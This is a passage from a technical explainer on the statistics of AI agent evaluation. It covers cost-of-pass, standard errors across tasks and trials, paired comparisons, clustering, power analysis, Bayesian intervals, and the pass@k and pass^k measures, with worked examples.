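The cost-of-pass is $0.01/0.80 = \$0.0125$ for the cheaper system and $0.21/0.90 \approx \$0.233$ for the more expensive one. The second figure is almost 19 times the first. The formula doesn't include the cost of an error, so the cheaper system would still have the lower cost-of-pass if every error cost a million dollars.

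This is reasonable only if someone or something detects every failure without extra effort or expense, and the agent can then try again from the same starting point with nothing lost. Programs that must pass reliable tests and proofs that a computer can check come close to meeting these conditions. A payment to the wrong account doesn't, because no test reveals the error beforehand and a second attempt doesn't bring the money back.

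Even when failures are detectable, checking usually costs something. If a person has to check each attempt at a cost of $k$, the cost per success becomes $(C + k)/R$. For the two systems, the break-even point is where

$$\frac{0.01 + k}{0.80} = \frac{0.21 + k}{0.90},$$

which gives $k = \$1.59$. At a wage of $60 an hour, that is about a minute and a half of someone's time. If checking takes longer, the dearer system is cheaper overall, since it needs fewer attempts and therefore fewer checks.

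### Who sets the prices

Zellinger and Thomson leave the prices to the organisation that deploys the system. It knows its own business, but it may not bear the full cost of an error. Their own estimate for medical diagnosis shows the problem. They assume that a malpractice suit costs $500,000, that two thirds of suits involve a genuine error, that there is one suit per 100,000 diagnoses, and that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. The chance that an error leads to a suit is then

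$$\frac{\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{100{,}000}}{\tfrac{1}{100}} = \frac{1}{1{,}500},$$

and the price of an error is $500{,}000/1{,}500 \approx \$333$. (Their text also gives a figure of about $1,000, which doesn't follow from these numbers.) On this calculation, 1,499 of every 1,500 wrong diagnoses cost nothing, because the patient doesn't sue. A patient would put the price far higher, and so might a regulator. The estimate measures what errors cost the doctor or the hospital, which is a different quantity from the harm they do.

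Benchmark designers are in a weaker position because they don't know who will use the agent or for what. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to set penalties that match real harms, which is partly why they propose stating a threshold in the instructions. A stated threshold can be somewhat arbitrary and the test is still fair, because a good model can adjust to it. If the threshold is hidden, a cautious model scores better at high penalties and a bold one at low penalties, so developers will dispute the choice. However, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in their later paper, people rarely state a threshold when they ask for something. A test with no stated rule is closer to ordinary use, and it could also measure whether a model, without being told, treats an error about a lift's maximum load as worse than one about an acronym.

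Developers who sell agents are the least suited to choose the penalties used to rank them, since they could pick whichever ones favour their product. One safeguard is to report results over a range of penalties. Do Rosario and colleagues found that OpenAI's system stayed first at every penalty from 1 to 9, so its rank didn't depend on their choice of 4. Zellinger and Thomson recommend tables that show the best system at each combination of prices, and note that the same system is often best over a wide range.

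Evaluators can also publish the rates of right answers, errors and abstentions, along with the cost and duration of each trial. A hospital and a shop could then score the same results using their own weights, without running the benchmark again. For agents that take actions, a single error rate isn't enough, because it would count a badly worded email and a deleted database equally. Each kind of failure needs its own rate and weight, but a benchmark may have too few trials to estimate the rates of the rarest and most harmful kinds.

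## Estimating an expected score from repeated trials

The comparison of agents A and B treated B's expected score of 0.65 as known. In practice, an evaluator has to estimate an expected score from a limited number of trials, and the estimate will usually be too high or too low. The standard error is how far off the estimate typically is. Before calculating it, the evaluator has to decide whether the score should describe only the tasks in the benchmark or a wider population of similar tasks.

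### Averaging the trials, then the tasks

Suppose an agent attempts $M$ tasks, with $N_i$ trials at task $i$, and trial $j$ at that task scores $s_{ij}$. The evaluator first averages the trials within each task, then averages the tasks using weights $w_i$ that add up to 1:

$$\bar{s}_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i} s_{ij}, \qquad \hat{\mu} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\, \bar{s}_i.$$

If all $M$ tasks count equally, each has weight $1/M$. An agent that attempts four tasks five times each and passes 5, 4, 2 and 1 of the trials has task averages of 1.0, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, so its estimated expected score is 0.60.

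Averaging all 20 trials would also give 0.60, but only because every task has the same number of trials. Some trials fail because a server crashes or an account runs out of credit. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) drops these trials because they measure the infrastructure and not the agent, which can leave tasks with different numbers of trials. Suppose an agent passes all 8 trials of an easy task and fails the only 2 remaining trials of a hard one. The average of all 10 trials is 0.80, while the two-step estimate is 0.50. Dropping a crashed trial isn't safe if the agent caused the crash, for instance by using up the machine's memory.

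### The variance of the estimate

Let $\mu_i$ be the agent's expected score on task $i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ its within-task variance. To keep the formulas short, assume equal weights and $N$ independent trials at every task. For a given set of tasks, the average of $N$ trials at task $i$ has variance $\sigma_i^2/N$, so the average over all tasks has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu} \mid \text{tasks}) = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{\sigma_i^2}{N}.$$

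If the tasks are themselves a random sample from a wider population, the expected scores $\mu_i$ also depend on which tasks happened to be in the sample. Call their variance across the population $\tau^2$, the between-task variance. The average of $M$ of them has variance $\tau^2/M$. According to the law of total variance, the full variance is the average of the first part plus the variance due to the choice of tasks:

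$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2}{MN},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the mean within-task variance. The standard error is the square root of this.

If an agent solves half the tasks in a population with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.5, the between-task variance is $0.2^2 = 0.04$ and the mean within-task variance is $(0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17$. With 20 tasks and one trial each, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.21/20} = 0.10$. Running ten trials per task reduces it to 0.053, but adding trials without adding tasks cannot reduce it below $\sqrt{0.04/20} = 0.045$.

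All this is textbook statistics, but people who tested language models rarely used it before *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) set out the formulas for them. Technical reports at the time usually printed the highest score in bold without checking whether chance could explain the lead. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models included confidence intervals, but Miller, who works at Anthropic, argued that some were probably too narrow and others too wide. A 95% confidence interval is usually the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If the method's assumptions hold, intervals built this way contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments.

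### The benchmark itself or a wider population

Running more trials on the same tasks reduces only the second term of the variance. If the goal is to estimate the agent's expected score on the benchmark itself, the first term disappears because the estimate doesn't have to generalize to other tasks, and enough trials can make it as precise as needed. An estimate for a wider population of tasks stays uncertain even if the evaluator knows the agent's exact success rate on every benchmark task, since other tasks might be easier or harder.

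Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show how large the difference can be. They simulated 20 pass-or-fail trials on each of 20 imaginary tasks, drawing each task's success probability at random between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.4825. The correct standard error for the wider population of tasks was 0.073. Pooling the trials as if they came from 400 separate tasks gave 0.025, about a third of the correct value. Counting only trial noise, which is what matters for the average score on those 20 tasks, gave 0.020, so the pooled figure is wrong for both purposes.

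The variance formula gives the values to expect on average from such a set-up, where $\tau^2 = 1/12$ and $\sigma^2 = 1/6$. Milletarì and Kundu's 0.073 is slightly above the 0.068 in the table because their 20 tasks happened to be more spread out than average.

| Trials at each of 20 tasks | Standard error, wider population | Standard error, these 20 tasks | Pooled trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.112 | 0.091 | 0.112 |
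| 5 | 0.076 | 0.041 | 0.050 |
| 20 | 0.068 | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.065 | 0.009 | 0.011 |

Both standard errors are easy to calculate from real results. For the wider population, use the spread of the task averages:

$$SE_{\text{population}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (\bar{s}_i - \hat{\mu})^2}{M(M-1)}}.$$

Trial noise needs no separate term, because the task averages already contain it. In the four-task example, the squared distances from 0.60 add up to 0.40, so the standard error is $\sqrt{0.40/12} = 0.18$. For the benchmark itself, let $v_i$ be the sample variance of the trials at task $i$ (the sum of squared distances from the task's average, divided by $N-1$). Then

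$$SE_{\text{benchmark}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i v_i}{M^2 N}}.$$

The four sample variances are 0, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.20, which gives $\sqrt{0.70/80} = 0.094$. This calculation needs at least two trials per task.

A common way to estimate the noise in a benchmark score is to run the whole benchmark several times and take the standard deviation of the run averages. In a simulation with 100 tasks and five runs, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that this estimate had about 500 times the variance of one based on the individual tasks, so its typical error was about 22 times as large. It is less precise because it uses only the five run averages instead of all 500 individual results. It also leaves out the between-task variance, which is why Wang calls the confidence intervals in the Terminal-Bench paper incorrect.

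Whether that is a mistake depends on what readers take the score to mean. Wang makes an exception for a driving test with published questions, because only those questions matter. Most people who read a Terminal-Bench score want to know how well the agent handles a terminal in general, so the wider interval seems right for them. But the wider interval assumes that the tasks are a random sample, and benchmark designers usually pick tasks by hand. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, running more trials doesn't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks, and neither standard error measures the error this causes.

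### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in single-trial scores that comes from real differences between tasks:

$$\rho = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

The intraclass correlation is 1 if an agent gets the same score every time it attempts a given task, and 0 if every task has the same expected score and all the variation is chance. The estimate of $\tau^2$ is the variance of the task averages minus the trial noise in each average. In the four-task example, the variance is $0.40/3 = 0.133$ and the noise is $0.175/5 = 0.035$, so the estimate is 0.098. The intraclass correlation is then $0.098/(0.098 + 0.175) = 0.36$.

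Its main use is to predict what repetition will gain. With $N$ trials per task, the variance of the estimated score falls to

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}$$

of its value with one trial. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) reports intraclass correlations between 0.304 and 0.774 on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, depending on the model. Five trials per task would cut the standard error by a third at the bottom of that range and by only a tenth at the top. In an example of Miller's with $\rho = 1/3$, two trials per task remove a third of the variance and four remove half, but even unlimited trials can't remove more than two thirds.

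The same study recommends trusting a gain in accuracy only if the intraclass correlation also rises. This is too strict, because the correlation depends on both the agent and the set of tasks, and it can fall when the agent improves. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest has an intraclass correlation of 1. A better agent that solves every task with probability 0.9 has an intraclass correlation of 0, because its success rate is the same on every task.

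Lowering the temperature can raise the intraclass correlation without improving the estimate. Miller imagines true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature 0, the model answers each question the same way every time, so trial noise vanishes, but the between-task variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. An estimate from one trial per question is exactly as noisy as before, and running more trials per question no longer reduces the noise.

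### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

If two agents attempt the same tasks, the evaluator should subtract their averages task by task and work with the differences. Let $\bar{d}$ be the mean of the differences $d_i = \bar{s}_{A,i} - \bar{s}_{B,i}$. Its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{d}) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu}_A) + \mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu}_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{\mu}_A, \hat{\mu}_B).$$

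Tasks that are hard for one agent tend to be hard for the other, so the covariance between their scores is positive and the variance of the difference is smaller. If the sample happens to include many hard tasks, both scores drop, and subtracting one from the other removes most of that shared effect. Subtraction doesn't remove trial noise, which is independent for each agent, so pairing works best with repeated trials.

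Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and two typical models that solve about half of them.

| Method | Smallest difference that is significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| Separate scores, one trial per problem | 11 points |
| Separate scores, many trials | 8 points |
| Paired differences, one trial | 8 points |
| Paired differences, many trials | 2 to 4 points |

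Wang also uses more than 100,000 pairs of models to derive a rule of thumb for published results with one trial per task. The paired standard error of the difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/M}$. On 500 tasks with a success rate of 80%, this standard error is 1.8 points, so a lead below about 3.5 points could easily be chance. Wang tested the rule only on pass-or-fail scores and did not adjust for groups of related tasks.

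*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives a small example of pairing and repetition. One configuration led another by 0.054 on five coding tasks with one trial each. A single task, on which the scores differed by 0.300, accounted for the whole lead. After three trials per task, the difference on that task was 0 and the average lead was 0.0035. This lead was 2.41 standard errors above 0, short of the 2.776 needed for significance with five tasks. The usual threshold of 1.96 is too low here because five differences give only a rough estimate of their own spread.

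Pairing also requires the tasks to be identical in practice. Jarmak describes a planned comparison in which one configuration would have worked on a modified copy of the code and the other on the original. Although the task names matched, subtracting the scores would not have cancelled out the tasks' difficulty.

The standard error of a difference between scores also depends on whether the claim is about the benchmark's tasks or a wider population of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu tested the model Qwen-3.8-27b on 98 retail tasks from ThinkingBox, Microsoft's benchmark of business tasks, before and after extra training. Its score rose from 0.640 to 0.679. The two scores have standard errors of 0.041 and 0.042. If the scores were independent, their difference would have a standard error of 0.059, but the published figure is 0.008. That matches what trial noise alone would produce with 20 trials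 per task, so it seems to cover only uncertainty about these 98 tasks. The increase is good evidence that the training helped on them. A claim about retail tasks in general would also have to account for how the gain varies from task to task. The observed pass rate rose on 45 tasks, fell on 16 and stayed the same on 37.

A leaderboard involves many comparisons at once. If ten equally good agents produced nine independent comparisons, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false lead would be $1 - 0.95^9 = 37\%$. Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each comparison. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such tests, applied a correction to one public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant.

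### Tasks that come in groups

The variance formula assumes independent tasks, but benchmark tasks often share a source, such as a code project or a passage of text. An agent that misunderstands the source may fail every task based on it. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error of one model's score.

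The adjustment starts with the signed difference between each score and the overall average. These differences are added within each source, and each source's total is squared. Taking the square root of the sum of these squares and then dividing by the number of tasks gives the clustered standard error. Differences with the same sign within a source add together, which makes the standard error larger.

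For planning, a simpler formula is enough. If each source supplies $m$ tasks, and $r$ is the correlation between the scores of tasks from the same source, grouping multiplies the variance by

$$1 + (m-1)\,r.$$

If $r = 1$, the $m$ tasks from a source give no more information than one task, and if $r = 0$, grouping tasks by source doesn't make the estimate less precise. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested the effect of grouping on GSM-Symbolic, which generates school maths problems by changing the details in templates. The standard deviation of the score on 100 problems was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when 10 problems came from each of 10 templates.

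Code projects have a much weaker effect. On SWE-bench Verified, the correlation between tasks from the same project was only 0.034 for the median agent. Even so, choosing 20 tasks from each of two projects gave a standard deviation 1.25 times that of choosing 40 tasks at random, so those 40 tasks were about as informative as 26 random ones. Qiu could predict that ratio to within 3% from the public results of ten earlier agents, after adjusting for the limited number of projects and tasks available.

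Results from earlier agents are especially useful when tasks come from few sources. Qiu built 95% intervals by repeatedly resampling the projects that the tasks came from. These intervals contained the correct score only 53% of the time with two projects, and never with one, because resampling a single project always gives the same project. Ordinary intervals, widened using the correlation from earlier agents, contained the correct score 94% to 95% of the time.

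### How many trials a comparison needs

Power analysis calculates in advance how much data a comparison needs. The evaluator chooses the smallest difference $\delta$ worth detecting, the acceptable chance of finding a difference when none exists (usually 5%), and the power, the chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ if it exists (usually 80%). With the usual values, $\delta$ must be about $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80$ standard errors.

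Suppose an evaluator knows that agent A always scores 0.60 and wants to find out whether B's true average of 0.65 is higher. B's trials have a variance of $0.65 \times 0.35 = 0.2275$, so the required number is

$$n = \frac{2.80^2 \times 0.2275}{0.05^2} \approx 710.$$

If A were also a pass-or-fail agent, with a success rate of 0.60, its variance of 0.24 would raise the requirement to about 1,470 trials of each agent. Halving the difference in expected score roughly quadruples the number of trials needed.

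With only 100 trials of B, the standard error would be 0.048, and the power would be about 18%. B's observed lead would have to be at least 0.094 to be significant, so any significant lead would be nearly double the true lead of 0.05, or more. Jarmak warns of this exaggeration in small studies and advises evaluators to set $\delta$ to the smallest difference that would change their decision, before they see any results.

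For a benchmark, Miller gives the number of tasks needed as

$$M = \frac{2.80^2}{\delta^2}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{N_A} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{N_B}\right).$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance across tasks of the difference between the agents' expected scores. In one of Miller's examples, $\omega^2 = 1/9$ and each agent's mean within-task variance is 1/6. (Miller's text derives 1/9 from a correlation of 0.5 between the agents' expected scores, but that would give 1/12. A value of 1/9 requires a correlation of 1/3.) With 198 tasks, running 10 trials per task instead of 1 reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Unlimited trials would reduce it only to 6.6. Even with no trial noise, detecting a 3-point difference would take 969 tasks, more than most agent benchmarks have.

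### Small samples and success rates near 0 or 1

The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent scores follow a bell-shaped normal distribution. With few trials and a success rate near 0 or 1, the distribution is lopsided because the average can't go beyond the end of the scale. The estimated standard error is also unreliable, since it comes from the same few results. An agent with a true success rate of 0.9 passes 20 trials out of 20 about 12% of the time. The formula then gives a standard error of 0, even though the agent fails 10% of the time on average.

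*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends two alternatives. The Wilson interval contains every success rate that would make the observed result unsurprising, with the standard error calculated from each candidate rate instead of the observed one. The Bayesian method starts from a prior, a probability distribution for what the evaluator believes before seeing the data. If the prior treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after $a$ successes and $b$ failures the updated distribution is a beta distribution with parameters $a + 1$ and $b + 1$. Its middle 95% is a credible interval.

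| Successes in 20 trials | Normal approximation | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.28 to 0.72 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| 19 | 0.85 to 1.05 | 0.76 to 0.99 | 0.76 to 0.99 |
| 20 | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0.84 to 1.00 | 0.84 to 1.00 |

Even 100 observations may be too few for the normal approximation. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, its 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time at that sample size, while the Wilson and Bayesian intervals did so close to 95% of the time. The package described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports no statistics for fewer than 15 observations.

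The Bayesian method also gives the probability that one agent's expected score is higher than another's, which is what evaluators usually want to know. If B passes 65 of 100 trials, the probability that its expected score is above A's 0.60 is about 84%. A conventional test of the same data would show only that the difference is not significant. The 84% depends on the prior, but with 100 trials any reasonable prior gives a similar figure.

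### Bayesian estimates for whole benchmarks

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) extends the Bayesian method to many tasks. It gives each task its own uniform prior, so the estimated pass rate for a task with $a$ passes in $N$ trials is $(a+1)/(N+2)$, and it averages these estimates over the benchmark. For graded results such as "correct", "partly correct" and "refused", it adds one imaginary result to each category and then applies the scoring function's weights. Its uncertainty formula covers only the benchmark's own tasks, not a wider population of tasks.

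When every agent gets $N$ trials per task, this method ranks agents in the same order as the plain average, because it turns an average of $p$ into $(Np + 1)/(N + 2)$. But the estimate can be badly wrong when $N$ is small. An agent that passes 90% of 500 tasks in a single run gets an estimate of $1.9/3 = 63\%$, with a 95% interval of about 61% to 65%. The uniform prior is reasonable for one task, but assuming it separately for 500 tasks amounts to being nearly certain, before the agent has attempted anything, that its average is close to 50%. Hariri and colleagues ran up to 80 trials per question, and with 80 the effect is small.

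Hierarchical Bayesian models avoid this problem by learning the distribution of success rates from all the tasks together. A simplified version shows how they work. The estimate for each task is a compromise between its own average and the overall average:

$$\hat{\mu}_i = b\,\bar{s}_i + (1-b)\,\hat{\mu}, \qquad b = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/N}.$$

In the four-task example, $b = 0.098/(0.098 + 0.035) = 0.74$. The task with five passes in five trials gets an estimate of $0.74 \times 1 + 0.26 \times 0.60 = 0.90$ instead of 1, and the overall estimate stays at 0.60. A task's own results get more weight when it has more trials. A full model also estimates how uncertain $\tau^2$ and $\sigma^2$ are and can include further levels, such as groups of related tasks.

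The UK AI Security Institute built its statistics package around hierarchical models. The package, described in *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), is designed for evaluations with nested data and few observations, which are common when each trial of an advanced agent is expensive. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* used the package to estimate how much reasoning improves performance. When the amount of data changed, the hierarchical models' estimates moved a quarter as much as those from resampling groups of tasks.

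Bowyer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in simulations of grouped tasks, where only a Bayesian model of the groups gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size. The test favoured this model because the simulated data came from the distributions it assumed. When they changed the distributions, its coverage generally remained at least as good as the normal approximation's. For a benchmark with several hundred independent tasks and scores well away from 0 and 1, the standard error of the task averages is simpler and should give nearly the same answer.

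### Dividing a fixed budget between tasks and trials

If suitable tasks already exist and only trials cost money, an evaluator can best estimate performance on a wider population of tasks by attempting as many tasks as possible once each. For a fixed total number of trials, $\sigma^2/(MN)$ stays the same however the trials are divided, while $\tau^2/M$ shrinks with every added task. For 400 trials and success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, the results are as follows.

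| Tasks | Trials per task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 0.025 |
| 200 | 2 | 0.029 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.035 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.068 |

The top row shows the incorrect figure that results from pooling 20 trials on each of 20 tasks. A single trial per task gives no information about within-task variance, so it is worth repeating at least some tasks. If the tasks come from a few sources, adding tasks from new sources usually helps more than adding tasks from the same ones.

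New tasks usually cost money, because someone has to write and check them. If a new task costs as much as $c$ trials, the variance for a given budget is lowest when the number of trials per task is about

$$N = \sqrt{c\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}} = \sqrt{c\,\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}.$$

With $c = 25$ and $\rho = 1/3$, the best number is 7 trials per task. A budget equivalent to 5,000 trials then covers 156 tasks and gives a standard error of 0.026. The same budget would give 0.036 with either one trial at each of 192 tasks or 50 trials at each of 66 tasks. Moderate departures from the best number raise the standard error only slightly, so a rough estimate of $\rho$ from a pilot study is good enough.

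Comparing two similar agents requires more trials per task, because pairing removes most of the between-task variance but leaves the trial noise. In the formula, $\omega^2$, the variance across tasks of the difference between the agents' expected scores, replaces $\tau^2$. If those scores have a correlation of 0.9, the best number of trials per task for each agent in the same example rises from 7 to 16. Repeating trials can help even more when the agents are two versions of one model. When Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare versions trained from the same starting point, the standard error due to the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the standard error due to trial noise.

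To estimate the expected score on the benchmark itself, the evaluator must attempt every task but can divide the trials unevenly. The variance is lowest when the number of trials at each task is proportional to $w_i \sigma_i$, its weight times the standard deviation of its scores. For two equally weighted tasks with success rates of 0.9 and 0.5, the standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.5, so 80 trials should be split 30 and 50. Compared with an even split, that lowers the standard error only from 0.046 to 0.045. The reduction is much larger on a benchmark where the agent always passes or always fails most of the tasks, since repeating those tasks doesn't reduce the error. But the evaluator can't identify them from two or three trials, because an agent with a success rate of 0.8 passes three times in a row about half the time.

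## Success at least once and success every time

An agent with a success rate of 0.8 on a task passes three trials in a row about half the time, since $0.8^3 = 0.51$. It almost always passes at least one of the three, since $1 - 0.2^3 = 0.99$. The number that matters depends on how people use the agent. A programmer with good tests can run it three times and keep any version that passes. An airline that gets the same refund request from three customers needs the right answer all three times.

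For a task with success probability $p$ and $k$ independent trials, the two measures are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k.$$

Evaluators calculate pass@k and pass^k for each task and then average each over the benchmark. The 2021 paper on OpenAI's Codex model introduced the standard estimator of pass@k, and Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with *τ-bench* in 2024. At $k = 1$, both equal pass@1, the average success rate. As $k$ grows, pass@k rises towards the share of tasks that the agent can ever solve, and pass^k falls towards the share that it never fails.

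### Estimating the two measures

Suppose the agent succeeds in $c$ of $N$ trials at a task. The standard estimators look at every possible group of $k$ trials among those $N$. Writing $\binom{N}{k}$ for the number of such groups, $\binom{c}{k}$ of them contain only successes and $\binom{N-c}{k}$ contain only failures, so the estimates are

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^{\wedge}k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-c}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}.$$

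Both estimators are unbiased, meaning that the average of each over all possible results of the $N$ trials equals the true value. They require at least $k$ trials.

A simpler method, the plug-in estimate, replaces $p$ with the observed success rate $c/N$. Its result can be very different from the unbiased estimate. After 8 successes in 10 trials, the plug-in estimate of pass^8 is $0.8^8 \approx 16.8\%$. The unbiased estimate is 2.2%, because only one of the 45 possible groups of eight trials contains no failure.

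The plug-in estimate of 16.8% is exactly right if the true success rate is 0.8. But an agent with that success rate gets exactly 8 successes in 10 trials only 30% of the time, so the plug-in estimate would be wrong the other 70% of the time.

| Successes in 10 trials | Probability if $p = 0.8$ | Plug-in estimate of pass^8 | Unbiased estimate of pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.107 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
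| 9 | 0.268 | 0.430 | 0.200 |
| 8 | 0.302 | 0.168 | 0.022 |
| 7 | 0.201 | 0.058 | 0 |
| 6 or fewer | 0.121 | below 0.02 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.287 | 0.168 |

The plug-in estimate averages 0.287, which is 70% too high. Milletarì and Kundu explain that raising a probability to the power $k$ is a convex function, so a lucky sample raises the estimate by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it. For $k = 2$, the average of the plug-in estimate is

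$$p^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{N},$$

and the second term is the bias. Another way to see the problem is that the plug-in method lets the same observed success count several times within one group of $k$, as if each repeat were a new trial. For pass@k the bias goes the other way, and the estimate is too low. On both measures, the plug-in method therefore makes an agent look more consistent than it is.

For a single task, the unbiased estimate is hardly more accurate than the plug-in estimate. In this example, its standard deviation is 0.30, compared with 0.29 for the plug-in estimate. The unbiased estimate is more useful when evaluators average over many tasks. With 100 tasks like this one, the random error of either average shrinks to about 0.03, but the plug-in average is still too high by 0.12. To get the standard error for a wider population of tasks, evaluators use the spread of the task estimates,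 as they would for an ordinary average.

### The best and the worst of several trials

Pass@k and pass^k are both expected scores for a group of $k$ trials instead of a single trial. Pass@k scores the group by its best trial, and pass^k uses its worst trial. An evaluator can also score a group in either way when the scores are graded. Agent A always scores 0.60, so its best and worst trials both score 0.60. Agent B scores 1 with probability 0.65 and 0 otherwise, so the best of its three trials scores 1 unless all three fail, and the worst scores 0 unless all three succeed.

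| | One trial | Best of three | Worst of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Agent B | 0.65 | $1 - 0.35^3 = 0.957$ | $0.65^3 = 0.275$ |

B is slightly ahead on a single trial, very far ahead if the user can keep the best of three results, and far behind if all three have to be good.

Keeping the best result requires a way to recognise it. A user who picks one of B's three results at random still has an expected score of 0.65. Suppose that a checker accepts every good result but also one bad result in five, and that the user takes the first result it accepts. Each trial then gives an accepted good result with probability 0.65, an accepted bad one with probability 0.07, and a rejected one with probability 0.28. Within three trials, the user gets a good result with probability

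$$0.65 \times (1 + 0.28 + 0.28^2) = 0.88.$$

Even with unlimited trials, this probability can't exceed $0.65/0.72 = 0.90$, although pass@k approaches 1. Like cost-of-pass, the best of $k$ assumes that every trial starts from the same state and that failed trials do no harm.

### Agents with the same average

Two agents can each pass half of their trials in different ways. A steady agent solves the same half of the tasks every time and never solves the rest, while an erratic agent has a 50% chance of solving any given task on each trial.

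| | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Erratic agent | 0.50 | 0.875 | 0.125 |

If an agent's average success rate is $\bar{p}$, its pass^k must lie between $\bar{p}^k$ and $\bar{p}$, and its pass@k between $\bar{p}$ and $1-(1-\bar{p})^k$. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the example of a financial technology company that launches a refund agent after measuring a pass@1 of 0.72. Given only that average, the agent's pass^5 could be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.72. The lowest value, $0.72^5$, is correct only if every task is equally hard for the agent.

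Pass^k measures success on repeated trials of the same task. If a user instead gives the agent three different tasks chosen at random, the steady agent and the erratic one each have a $0.5^3 = 0.125$ chance of solving all three. A high pass^k therefore doesn't mean that an agent can complete a long list of different tasks without a failure.

Comparing pass@k at several values of $k$ can help explain why an agent has improved. Milletarì and Kundu did this for Qwen-3.8-27b before and after its reinforcement training, using all the ThinkingBox tasks. The trained model was clearly better at pass@1, but the difference was no longer significant at $k = 5$, and the two models were almost indistinguishable at $k = 20$. Milletarì and Kundu take this to mean that training mainly made the agent more likely to solve tasks it could already solve occasionally. The arithmetic supports this interpretation,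 because raising the success rate on a task from 0.3 to 0.5 increases pass@20 only from 0.999 to 1.000, while raising it from 0 to 0.1 increases pass@20 from 0 to 0.88. If training had enabled the agent to solve many tasks it could never solve before, the gap at $k = 20$ would have been large.

### Trials that share a hidden condition

All these formulas assume that the trials are independent and have the same success probability. But trials can share a condition that the evaluator hasn't recorded. For example, *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with simulated customers of different personalities, and on one task the pass rate was 50% with some personalities and 100% with others. The customer-support experiment had only 19 simulations across five tasks, so these rates are very rough.

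Suppose an agent always succeeds with half its customers and succeeds half the time with the rest, so its average success rate is 0.75.

| | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|
| New customer in each trial | $1 - 0.25^3 = 0.98$ | $0.75^3 = 0.42$ |
| Same customer in all three trials | $(1 + 0.875)/2 = 0.94$ | $(1 + 0.125)/2 = 0.56$ |

Trials that share a customer are more likely to succeed or fail together, which raises pass^3 and lowers pass@3 without changing the average. The company should report the bottom row if one customer keeps coming back with the same request, and the top row if different customers make it.

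If an evaluator runs every trial under a single condition, such as with one simulated customer or during one quiet night, even unlimited trials won't show how the agent performs under other conditions. The trials should vary in the same ways as real use, which may mean spreading them over several days and simulated users.

Counting the tests of one program as separate trials is an extreme form of the same mistake. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, describe evaluators who put the number of unit tests in the formula for pass@k where the number of trials should be. If a program passes 4 of its 10 tests, the formula gives a "pass@5" of

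$$1 - \binom{6}{5}\bigg/\binom{10}{5} = 0.976.$$

If tests are counted as trials, a program that passes 2 of 5 tests can score 1.000 for success at least once, even though it failed the task and the agent had only one trial. In a simulation by Jiang and colleagues, this error produced scores of 0.96 to 0.98 for agents whose correct scores were between 0 and 0.13. They call the mistake current practice, but their evidence for its size comes from simulated agents. They also ran a coding agent once on each of five SWE-bench Verified tasks. Its patches passed 80% of the hidden tests on average, but it solved only one task.

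The corrected measure, reliability@k, is still the chance of at least one success in $k$ trials, so an agent that succeeds in one trial out of five can score highly. Someone who wants to know whether an agent succeeds every time needs pass^k.

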